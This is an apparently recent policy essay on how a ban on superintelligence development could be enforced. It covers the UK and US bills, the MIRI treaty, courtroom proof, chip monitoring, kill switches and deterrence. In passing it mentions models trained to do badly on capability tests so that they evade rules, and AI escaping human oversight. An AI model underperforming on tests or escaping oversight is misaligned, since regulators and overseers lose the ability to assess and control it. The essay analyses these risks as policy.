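Both bills therefore punish work towards superintelligence before anyone has built it. The UK offence is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to show that a system was finished. They could prove the offence from emails, budgets and job advertisements. Plenty of evidence exists now, since several companies say publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence and Meta has named a laboratory after it. Companies would presumably stop saying so once the law passed. American defendants would also have an innocent explanation for any memo that mentions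 superintelligence, because the White House now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

### Proving what a system can do

A list of forbidden capabilities lets prosecutors act earlier. Their main evidence would be evaluations, which test a model under controlled conditions. The US bill would have the new department monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their existence, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate. The government would therefore have some test results before any investigation began. This approach suits hacking fairly well, because an evaluator can test whether the model can break into a protected computer, and a jury can understand the result.

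The capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research is much harder to test. In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That finding is probably close to the best evidence a prosecutor could get. Suppose that progress used to run at one unit a month and now runs at two. If AI accounts for more than half of the extra unit, the company would make between 1 and 1.5 units a month without it, so AI has raised the pace by between a third and 100%. Reason considers it debatable whether even a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and an increase of a third is more debatable still.

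A defence lawyer would find other weaknesses. METR's estimate concerns a company's whole research programme, while a criminal charge would concern a particular system. Well-specified tasks leave out a large part of research, such as deciding which problem is worth working on. Another expert could also dispute METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A regulator might reasonably open an investigation on this evidence, but a jury would have trouble convicting on it alone.

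Capability rules can also catch people who pose little danger. A hospital that downloads a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes may possess one that can hack into computers. The same rules could miss a developer who trains a model to do badly on tests, or whose testers never find the instructions that bring out its full ability.

The UK draft deals with part of the problem by defining a "material" improvement in a precursor skill as one that an expert in evaluation would consider meaningful. The Home Secretary could also prescribe tests that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence. But another part of ControlAI's draft could make the government's own tests hard to use in court. Inspectors may test a system without letting the developer watch, and the Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions that reveal nothing about the test's methods. This secrecy stops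 developers from training their models to pass. At trial, however, the defence would ask how the test worked, and a judge who thought a fair trial required disclosure could make the Crown either reveal the test or drop the charge.

### Proving how much compute someone used

If the rule is based on FLOP, prosecutors can prove how many a training run used with invoices, electricity records and data centre logs. Developers choose the size of a run in advance, so it would be hard for them to claim they didn't know it.

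Whether a training run broke the law could still be in doubt if it was near the threshold. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At full speed they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 50% of full speed the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the US bill's threshold of 10²⁵, but at 35% it is about 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Investigators who had only the electricity bill and the number of chips might be unable to rule out the lower figure, so they would need the training software's records. The law would also have to settle whether failed attempts and later rounds of training count towards the total. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into two that were each just under the threshold.

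An input rule is also a poor measure of danger. It would stop a very large model built only to forecast the weather but miss an important discovery that needed little compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, university researchers added similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. If the last step towards superintelligence were that cheap, prosecutors could easily prove breaches of a FLOP limit, but the most dangerous developer would not have committed one.

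A licensing law is easier to enforce in court than any of these definitions, because the offence is acting without permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A prosecutor or regulator would then have to show only that the model needed approval and that the company released it without any. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's suggestion of a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model is used to help build its successor. A breach of that rule would be similarly simple to prove, since investigators could compare two dates. Someone still has to judge whether a model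 is dangerous, but a regulator can do that with more time and expertise than a jury has, and without being sure beyond reasonable doubt.

### Intention and recklessness in AI research

Intention is hard to establish when the results of the work surprise the people doing it. A team that sets out to improve a model's programming ability and finds that the model can also do research has not intended to automate research. If intention were the only basis for conviction, a company could avoid liability by describing its aims modestly and not looking too closely at the results. Allowing conviction for recklessness as well covers many of these cases.

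American criminal law usually treats people as reckless only if they knew of a serious and unjustified risk and took it anyway. The best evidence would therefore come from inside the company, such as a forecast, a worrying test result, or an engineer's message asking for a delay. Unfortunately, this means the companies that test most carefully create the most evidence against themselves. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to show that the executive suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it, so an executive who never thought about the risk would probably avoid conviction.

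Under the UK draft she might not, because its test also covers people who fail to consider a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have taken seriously. English law had a similar rule for criminal damage until the House of Lords abandoned it in 2003 in *R v G*. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, not realising that the fire might spread, and caused about £1 million of damage. The judges thought it wrong to convict children for missing a risk that an adult would have seen. The draft avoids that injustice by comparing a scientist with other scientists, but it would still allow a life sentence for someone who never noticed the risk.

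The comparison might also help the accused. If four rival laboratories with the same knowledge did similar training runs, a defence lawyer would argue that reasonable experts evidently thought the risk acceptable. Prosecutors would reply that all the laboratories were reckless. The draft rules out following a voluntary safety code as a defence only for intentional development, so an executive charged with recklessness could still cite having followed one as evidence of care.

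### Models that already exist

The US bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is Reason's main complaint about the bill, but many laws work this way. For example, it can be a crime to possess explosives without a permit even if nothing explodes. Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw leading companies' existing models is more serious.

The sponsors would probably answer that this is the purpose of the bill. In their press release, they list hacking and automated research among the abilities discovered in AI models in recent months, and call it "unacceptable" that companies are racing ahead. Casar, quoted in the Orlando Advocate, says the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A pause that did not cover the most advanced existing systems would not achieve that.

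This answers the charge that the sponsors overlooked today's models, but it does not justify every part of the bill. The ban on precursor traits would outlast the pause, so the sponsors would need to explain why a model that passed the department's review should remain illegal because it could automate research. If nearly every large developer were in breach, prosecutors could also choose defendants for political reasons. A short period for owners to register their models and remove the forbidden traits would resolve much of this. Sanders could add one if he revives the bill in January, as TechRadar reports he intends to do.

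Reason also objects that executives could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors have a stronger case here, because reckless killing is a crime and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient with someone who knowingly takes a serious risk with many more lives. Recklessness becomes a problem when the prohibition is unclear. An executive can be aware of a risk that a model will learn to hack, but it is much less clear what it means to be aware of a risk that a model will "greatly accelerate" research.

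### The presumption of innocence in the UK draft

Clause 8 of ControlAI's draft presumes that work which materially improves a precursor skill carries a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the accused ignored the risk or unreasonably went ahead.

The wording leaves it unclear whether the accused could rebut this presumption. The next part of the same clause lets a court infer recklessness from a failure to take official precautions, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption of substantial risk has no such phrase. A judge might conclude that the phrase was left out deliberately, in which case a developer could not argue that a small improvement in hacking brought superintelligence no closer. An American court would probably reject a presumption that the accused could not rebut. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court overturned a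 murder conviction because the jury might have thought that the law required it to presume intent.

Clause 22 raises a bigger problem because prosecutors would not have to prove what a person who contributed to someone else's offence knew or intended. Instead, the defendant would have to show that she lacked intent, was reasonably ignorant and took precautions. If she failed to show any one of these, she would have no defence. If "show" means "prove on the balance of probabilities", a jury that found the evidence evenly balanced would have to convict her, and she could face life in prison.

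English courts have dealt with this sort of clause before. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with cocaine in his bag said he had not known what was in it. The drugs law, which also allowed a life sentence, required him to prove his ignorance. Most of the Law Lords thought the Human Rights Act let courts read the law as requiring the accused only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, after which the prosecution must disprove his claim beyond reasonable doubt. But in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords allowed the law to make a drunk person in charge of a car prove that he was unlikely to drive it. In an appeal decided at the same time, the judges refused to put a similar burden on a man accused of belonging to a banned organisation.

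Clause 22 looks more like the drugs case, because of the possible sentence and because much of the conduct it covers is ordinary work. A court would probably read it in the same gentler way, and Parliament could write that reading into the bill itself. Prosecutors would lose some cases against junior staff but few against executives, because company records usually show what executives knew.

### Vagueness

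Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or that officials can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that gave longer terms to repeat offenders whose earlier crimes had involved a serious potential risk of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was, and they reached inconsistent answers.

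The bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence seems open to the same attack, because a court would have to guess what might follow from a technology that nobody has built. The government's best reply would be that the six listed traits define the term and that "could lead to" merely explains why Congress chose them. Someone who trains a model to break into computers can hardly claim to have had no warning. *Johnson* itself left room for laws under which a jury judges the risk in what a defendant actually did, as it would on a recklessness charge.

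The Supreme Court is also more tolerant of vague rules for businesses, because a business can ask a regulator what a rule means. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a local law on selling drug paraphernalia, it added that requiring a guilty state of mind can make a vague law less unfair. Both points help the bill, though for the first months no working department would exist to answer questions. A court would probably uphold the FLOP threshold and the hacking trait. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is at more risk, but a judge could strike it and leave "automate" in place.

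### Code, model weights and research papers as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and much AI research consists of writing. Two cases about encryption, which governments once controlled as a weapon, show how judges have treated computer code.

When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech when cryptographers used it to explain their ideas. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had too much discretion and the courts too little oversight. The court then withdrew the decision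 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor in Ohio wanted to put encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does, as long as the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The export rules had changed by then, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed this test.

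Neither case concerned model weights. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise a model, and a judge might regard this as scientific communication. The government would have a good chance of defending a ban on possessing dangerous weights if it could show that the ban was aimed at what the model does. It would have an even better chance of defending a limit on training runs, because such a limit restricts an industrial process and applies regardless of what the developer thinks or says.

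Research papers get stronger protection, and the closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge stopped publication, partly because he thought wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. During the magazine's appeal, a newspaper published similar information. The government dropped the case and the article appeared. The appeals court never decided whether the government may suppress dangerous ideas that a writer has worked out independently.

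A government that wanted to suppress a paper on more efficient training would cite *The Progressive*, but its case would be harder to make. The judge in *The Progressive* relied on a law about nuclear secrets. The two sides disagreed about whether the article would help anyone build a bomb, but nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. With an AI paper, the government would have to argue both that the paper brought superintelligence closer and that superintelligence would be dangerous, and both claims would be disputed. The US bill mostly avoids this problem because it forbids developing, possessing, funding and deploying systems, but not writing about them. Restrictions on research itself, like those in the MIRI draft treaty, would be much more likely to fail in an American court.

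### One training run and four defendants

Suppose both bills are in force as they stand. A company rents chips to train a model that writes scientific software. The run will take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the US threshold, and the company follows every official precaution. Two-thirds of the way through, a routine test shows the model can plan and carry out AI experiments that would take the staff a week. The team leader reports this to the chief executive and recommends stopping, but the chief executive lets the run finish. A junior engineer who looks after the training data reads about the test in a group chat and carries on working. When the company extends its contract for the chips, it tells the cloud provider why. The finished model is better still, and for two weeks the chief executive allows it to choose and run experiments for its own successor.

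**The chief executive** is in serious trouble in both countries. American prosecutors would probably charge him with possessing and deploying a system that had a precursor trait, rather than over the training run, and they could prove what he knew from the team leader's report. His lawyers could argue about "greatly accelerate", but a model that runs week-long experiments by itself looks like automation. In Britain, the two weeks of unsupervised experiments would count as intentional automated research unless someone had approved each stage in advance. A charge of reckless development for finishing the run would be harder to prove. AI research is not one of the four listed precursor skills, so the presumption of substantial risk would not apply unless the model had also improved at a listed skill such as hacking. Without that presumption, prosecutors would need expert evidence to prove the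 risk, although the court would have to consider his failure to act on the test result.

The team leader would be fairly safe in the United States if she had no power to stop the run, because the bill's prison terms are for decision-makers and people acting on their own. In Britain, her report would be evidence that she took a reasonable step to prevent an offence, but it would also prove that she knew what the model could do. If she kept working on the run, the defence in clause 22 would fail because she could not show that she had no reason to know. Her best course would be to report the result to the authorities at once and rely on the schemes for self-reporting and whistleblowing.

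**The junior engineer** made no decisions, so the US bill's penalties would probably not apply to him. Prosecutors might try the general federal law against aiding and abetting, which treats anyone who knowingly helps commit a crime as guilty of it. They would need to prove that he understood what made the project illegal and meant to help it succeed, and his lawyer would argue that Congress had deliberately spared people in his position. Under the UK draft, he would become liable as a participant if he kept working after reading the group chat, because from then on he could reasonably have known that the project was illegal. Only his junior role would reduce his sentence.

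**The cloud provider** had no reason to be suspicious at first. In the United States, prosecutors might argue that it possessed the model because the weights were on its disks, but they could hardly call it reckless until the company told it about the test. If it extended the contract after that, it could be liable for helping. The UK draft would require it to report its suspicion to the Home Secretary or face a civil penalty, unless it had a reasonable excuse. Renting out the chips anyway could also amount to reckless facilitation, punishable by a fine. The account manager who signed the extension, however, took part as an individual in activities that contributed to the offence. If he knew about the test, clause 22 would expose him to the same maximum sentence as the chief executive.

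## How would a violation be found and stopped in time?

Authorities must find a prohibited training run before it finishes in order to stop it, and how long they have depends mostly on how many chips the developer is using. A very large cluster is easy to find but can finish a prohibited run in hours, while a small one may be hard to find but needs months or years. The MIRI draft treaty would therefore put known clusters under permanent supervision and give investigators longer to look for small ones.

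### Supervising known chips

A government must report any training run between the treaty's two limits, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to the treaty's technical body before the run starts, and give that body access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause in training if the model's abilities look worrying. It can also allow exceptions to the upper limit for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

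A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, but a government can forbid people to make them much stronger.

Inspectors cannot apply these limits unless they know where the chips are. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, recording its location and the chips' serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop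 making AI chips.

Most large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Clusters of fewer than about 1,000 H100s would have to move to a smaller number of secure sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Having fewer sites would save inspectors time and make the chips easier to disable if a government broke the treaty.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does. Fitting slower cables can therefore prevent a data centre from training large new models while still letting it run existing ones. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If these checks do not give enough assurance, the operator would have to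 switch the chips off.

### How long an unsupervised cluster would need

The time that 16 H100s, the largest unsupervised cluster, would need to reach a limit is:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call optimistic, and a number format (8-bit) in which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP this gives:

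10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The cluster would need almost three years at 35% utilisation, or about four years in the slower 16-bit format at 50% utilisation. Few people would find it practical to train a forbidden model this way. But the same cluster would reach the 10²³ limit on further training of older models in 73 days, so that limit is much less secure.

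Scher and colleagues do the same calculation for larger clusters and set out when the authorities should have found each size.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
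| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets look well matched to the danger only for the smallest clusters in each band. The authorities have until day 100 to find clusters of between 100 and 1,000 chips, but one with 900 chips could finish a prohibited run in 13 days. Clusters of several thousand chips could likewise finish well before the day 10 target. Scher and colleagues partly solve this problem by having governments track clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, but they offer no similar head start for smaller ones.

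### Finding undeclared chips

Investigators could start with supplier records, comparing several years of sales data from chip makers, distributors and server companies with the register. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. The records are less useful for finding smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

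ControlAI's draft UK bill would keep such records up to date. The main suppliers of AI computing power would have to list their customers, the amounts supplied and, as far as they knew, the purpose. They would also have to tell the Home Secretary regularly how much of their capacity went to each large customer. An official could then ask why a small company had suddenly rented a tenth of a supplier's chips.

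Electricity use reveals the largest sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and their power lines are visible from space. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. Scher and colleagues consider power monitoring useful only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more. They expect clusters of that size to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

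To find small clusters, investigators would depend more on tips and undercover work. A data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and equipment dealers, any of whom might mention an unusual job. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, but only in their own country, because undercover work abroad would violate another state's sovereignty.

Whistleblowers matter most when one government is checking on another, because a foreign inspector has few other ways to learn about a project inside a military base. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped people from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and have member states offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country. People working on a secret project may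 talk without payment if they fear superintelligence, but a government that knew this would presumably choose staff who don't fear it.

### Chips that report their location

Investigators would have much less to do if they could check chips' locations remotely. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server, using a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to a firm in California had not gone to Asia, but it could not identify the building. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one.

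By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built software of this kind, first for its Blackwell chips, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for advanced chips under export control. Both were responses to smuggling. A moratorium would also need to cover chips that never leave the country, including those bought years ago.

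Older chips are the main difficulty because they would need new firmware (the software built into the device), which an owner hiding a violation could refuse to install. Governments could have manufacturers bundle the tracking software with essential security updates, but Scher and colleagues expect this to work mainly on individuals. They doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

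A 2024 estimate held that mechanisms able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A 2025 paper citing that estimate reported little progress and suggested that the full two to five years still lay ahead. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another year or two. On that timetable, reliable remote monitoring would arrive between about 2028 and 2032, and a moratorium that started sooner would need inspectors on site.

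The authorities also can't tell from a chip's location what it is computing. The treaty allows for more ambitious mechanisms, including one that would let the authorities switch chips off remotely. That would be the quickest way to stop a run, but anyone who stole the codes could shut down data centres around the world.

### False alarms

A system that searches many sites for a few violators will usually flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose five of 10,000 sites are breaking the rules, and the monitoring catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. On average it will flag 4.75 violators and about 100 innocent sites, so inspectors who visited every flagged site would find a violation about once in 22 visits.

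A second check of the same accuracy, based on different evidence, would clear all but one of the 100 innocent sites and still flag an average of 4.5 violators. The two checks together would miss about one violator in ten. They also have to be independent. An aluminium smelter needs as much power as a large data centre, so it can look suspicious both in electricity records and in satellite images of its power lines. Chip sales records would probably clear it.

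False alarms would use up inspections quickly. The MIRI treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If all 105 or so flagged sites were in the same country, foreign inspectors would need more than five years to visit them. That country's own authorities would have to rule out most of the sites first, and its rivals would have to believe their findings.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the authorities do next. Suppose they shut each of the 100 innocent sites for a week, and a typical site has 1,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. The lost rent would be about $34 million, a small sum for the AI industry. But some of those sites might also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The authorities can reasonably send inspectors on weak evidence, but they should usually wait for stronger evidence before shutting a site down, unless a dangerous run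 is close to finishing.

### Powers to stop work before a trial

Under the MIRI treaty, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to hold a challenge inspection. Until then, officials from other member states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A 24-hour deadline is short enough to stop a prohibited training run on a few hundred chips, but 10,000 chips would do most of such a run in that time, so inspectors need to be at the largest sites already.

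The procedure for approving an inspection is a serious weakness. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, has to agree unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The country under inspection also has to approve the members of the team. A veto would keep the inspectors out, though it would also make the other side very suspicious, and both powers would still have their own intelligence services and all the technical body's data.

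Officials can act faster within a single country. Under clause 25 of the draft UK bill, the Home Secretary could authorise an inspector to enter business premises, but not private homes, without a judge's warrant. Inspectors could visit regulated chip suppliers and AI developers without suspecting them of anything. At other businesses, the Home Secretary would need reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was illegally developing superintelligence or illegally automating AI research, or was about to. The inspector could copy records, demand explanations and make staff help test an AI system.

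If an inspector found something, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice under clause 26, ordering a person to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment. She would have to believe, on reasonable grounds, that the person had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Under clause 27 she could also order the person to preserve evidence.

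The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction under clause 29 even if there had been no breach. For example, if a developer followed every official precaution but its model unexpectedly became good enough at hacking to threaten national security, she could order the developer to stop using the model for up to six months. She would first have to consider whether a less drastic measure would be enough, and she could renew the order only after reviewing it and giving Parliament her reasons.

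These powers are inconsistent in places. An emergency direction requires a model to have one of the draft's four precursor skills, such as hacking or manipulation, and automated AI research is not among them. If a model's only alarming ability were designing its own successor, the Home Secretary would have to rely on a suspension notice and show that a breach was at least likely. Suspension notices have no maximum length and need no report to Parliament, so in principle one could last for years. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so a company would have to seek judicial review in the ordinary courts. Parliament could extend the six-month limit to suspension notices and add a fast appeal against both orders without making either much less useful.

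The draft also tries to make sure officials can use these powers quickly. Clause 34 would require the government to prepare plans for issuing notices rapidly and coordinating the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces. The government would have to test the plans at least once every six months.

### The British "kill switch"

A written order stops a training run only if someone obeys it or the police turn off the power. In May 2026, Sobel and ControlAI proposed a more direct method in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This government bill updates 2018 rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

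The amendment would have allowed regulations giving a minister last-resort power to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems in it, during an emergency, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would have given as much notice as it could, so that the operator had a chance to challenge the order in the High Court. That notice would also have given a prohibited run more time to finish.

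ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal as possibly the first to define superintelligence in law, as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Ministers could also have used the proposed power against a cyberattack launched from a British data centre. Eleven MPs from several parties supported the proposal.

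The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported in early September. For a few days the government seemed interested in something similar. Howse (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

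A week later the government had rejected the switch. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone abroad built another. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related argument that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

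The government's argument is good against blocking finished models, which people can reach over the internet from anywhere, but weaker against a power to stop training. A large training run takes place in particular buildings, and closing them ends it, at least until the developer finds chips in another country. Being able to turn off data centres in Britain alone would do little for a worldwide moratorium, but every country that hosts large data centres would need some reliable way to turn them off.

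*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one could do more damage than the original problem. It adds that no emergency power would have prevented this year's incidents in which misconfigured tests let AI models reach real systems. Both points are reasonable for an AI agent misbehaving inside a busy company. A forbidden training run is a better target for a kill switch because it may last for weeks on chips that do nothing else.

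The government chose to gather information instead. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider changes to the cyber bill (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

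Accounts of the new clause differ. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller's *Cyber security*, about a Commons debate in late November, describes a power to collect information after an incident caused by loss of control over an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Neither account mentions a power to stop a training run, so a British moratorium would still need one.

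### What chip monitoring would miss

As training became more efficient, the 16-chip limit would have to fall too. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit would drop to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size could make the limits obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

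For this reason the treaty also restricts research, including work on more efficient training and faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Officials would have little physical evidence, because a new idea doesn't show up in electricity bills or sales records.

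False alarms would be worse here too, because people wrongly suspected would lose some of their privacy as well as their time. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so if officials screened them all with a 1% error rate, they would wrongly suspect about 700. Officials might do better to concentrate on the few hundred most important researchers and make it easy for colleagues to report violations.

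The treaty's approach to existing models is probably out of date. It focuses mostly on preventing new training, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that a model that could largely automate AI research would require controls on its use as well. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that such controls are becoming necessary. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a customer's ordinary programming questions from forbidden research, which is harder than spotting a new training run. The treaty requires chips to be turned off if inspectors cannot tell what they are being used for. If applied strictly, this rule could shut down many of the existing services that the treaty is supposed to allow.

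## Would the threat of prison or dissolution deter an AI developer?

Good monitoring also helps to deter, because a developer who expects inspectors to find a project has less reason to start it. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated crime as a risky investment, which a person avoids if the expected penalty (*qF* in the game between two rivals) is greater than the gain. Both can include things other than money, such as years in prison or fame.

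In the simplest version of the model, a 5% chance of twenty years in prison deters as well as a 50% chance of two years. This tempts governments to rely on severe penalties, because writing a longer sentence into law costs much less than hiring inspectors. The model fits AI developers poorly, because their gains could be enormous and success might put them beyond the reach of any court.

### Fines and the size of the prize

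Under ControlAI's draft UK bill, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined roughly £3 billion for a forbidden project that took a year, £2 billion of it at once and the rest in daily fines. If the project had a 10% chance of producing a system worth £300 billion to the company, the average gain would be £30 billion. The company would come out well ahead even if it were certain to pay the fine, so the fine might not deter executives who thought they had a chance of succeeding. The fine would outweigh the average gain only if the chance of success were below 1%, or below 0.5% if the company had an even chance of escaping conviction.

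Forfeiture of the model would deter the company more than the fine would, because the company would keep the prize only if it escaped conviction. In this example, it should hold back once the chance of conviction passes about 91%, where its expected gain of £2.7 billion roughly equals the expected fine. If the court also destroyed £10 billion worth of the company's own chips, a 70% chance would be enough. Either chance of conviction would still be hard to achieve. Both figures also depend on officials stopping the company from using the model before the trial, since it could otherwise earn a great deal from the model during, say, three years in court.

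Parliament could raise the fine, but this would add no deterrence once the fine exceeded what the company could pay. The draft might already allow a new £2 billion fine every day, which would total £730 billion over a year, more than any company of this size could pay. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to avoid doing it. If everything the company owns is worth £40 billion, a fine of £730 billion deters it no more than a fine of £40 billion.

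Small firms have even less to lose. The investors in a start-up that has raised £100 million can lose only that money. A 1% chance of the same prize is worth £3 billion on average, so no fine could deter owners who thought they had that chance.

American prosecutors have faced this problem in a chip-smuggling case. The local US attorney said that Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips, had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). It paid for the chips with more than $50 million from companies and individuals linked to China. A court could fine it up to twice its gross gain from the crime (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*), but a shell company is unlikely to have the money. A moratorium law could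 reduce the problem by requiring developers to post a large bond before using a big cluster. It could also punish whoever supplied the money and the chips, as both bills try to do.

### Prison for founders and for staff

Prison avoids the judgment-proof problem because a company that can pay its chief executive's fine cannot serve his sentence for him. It may still fail to deter founders, because the people who run leading AI companies are mostly rich already, and several believe that their systems would do immense good or that a worse rival would otherwise win. In Becker's model, those beliefs count towards the gain from breaking the law. Someone who thought he was saving the world from a rival's AI might accept a high risk of twenty years in prison.

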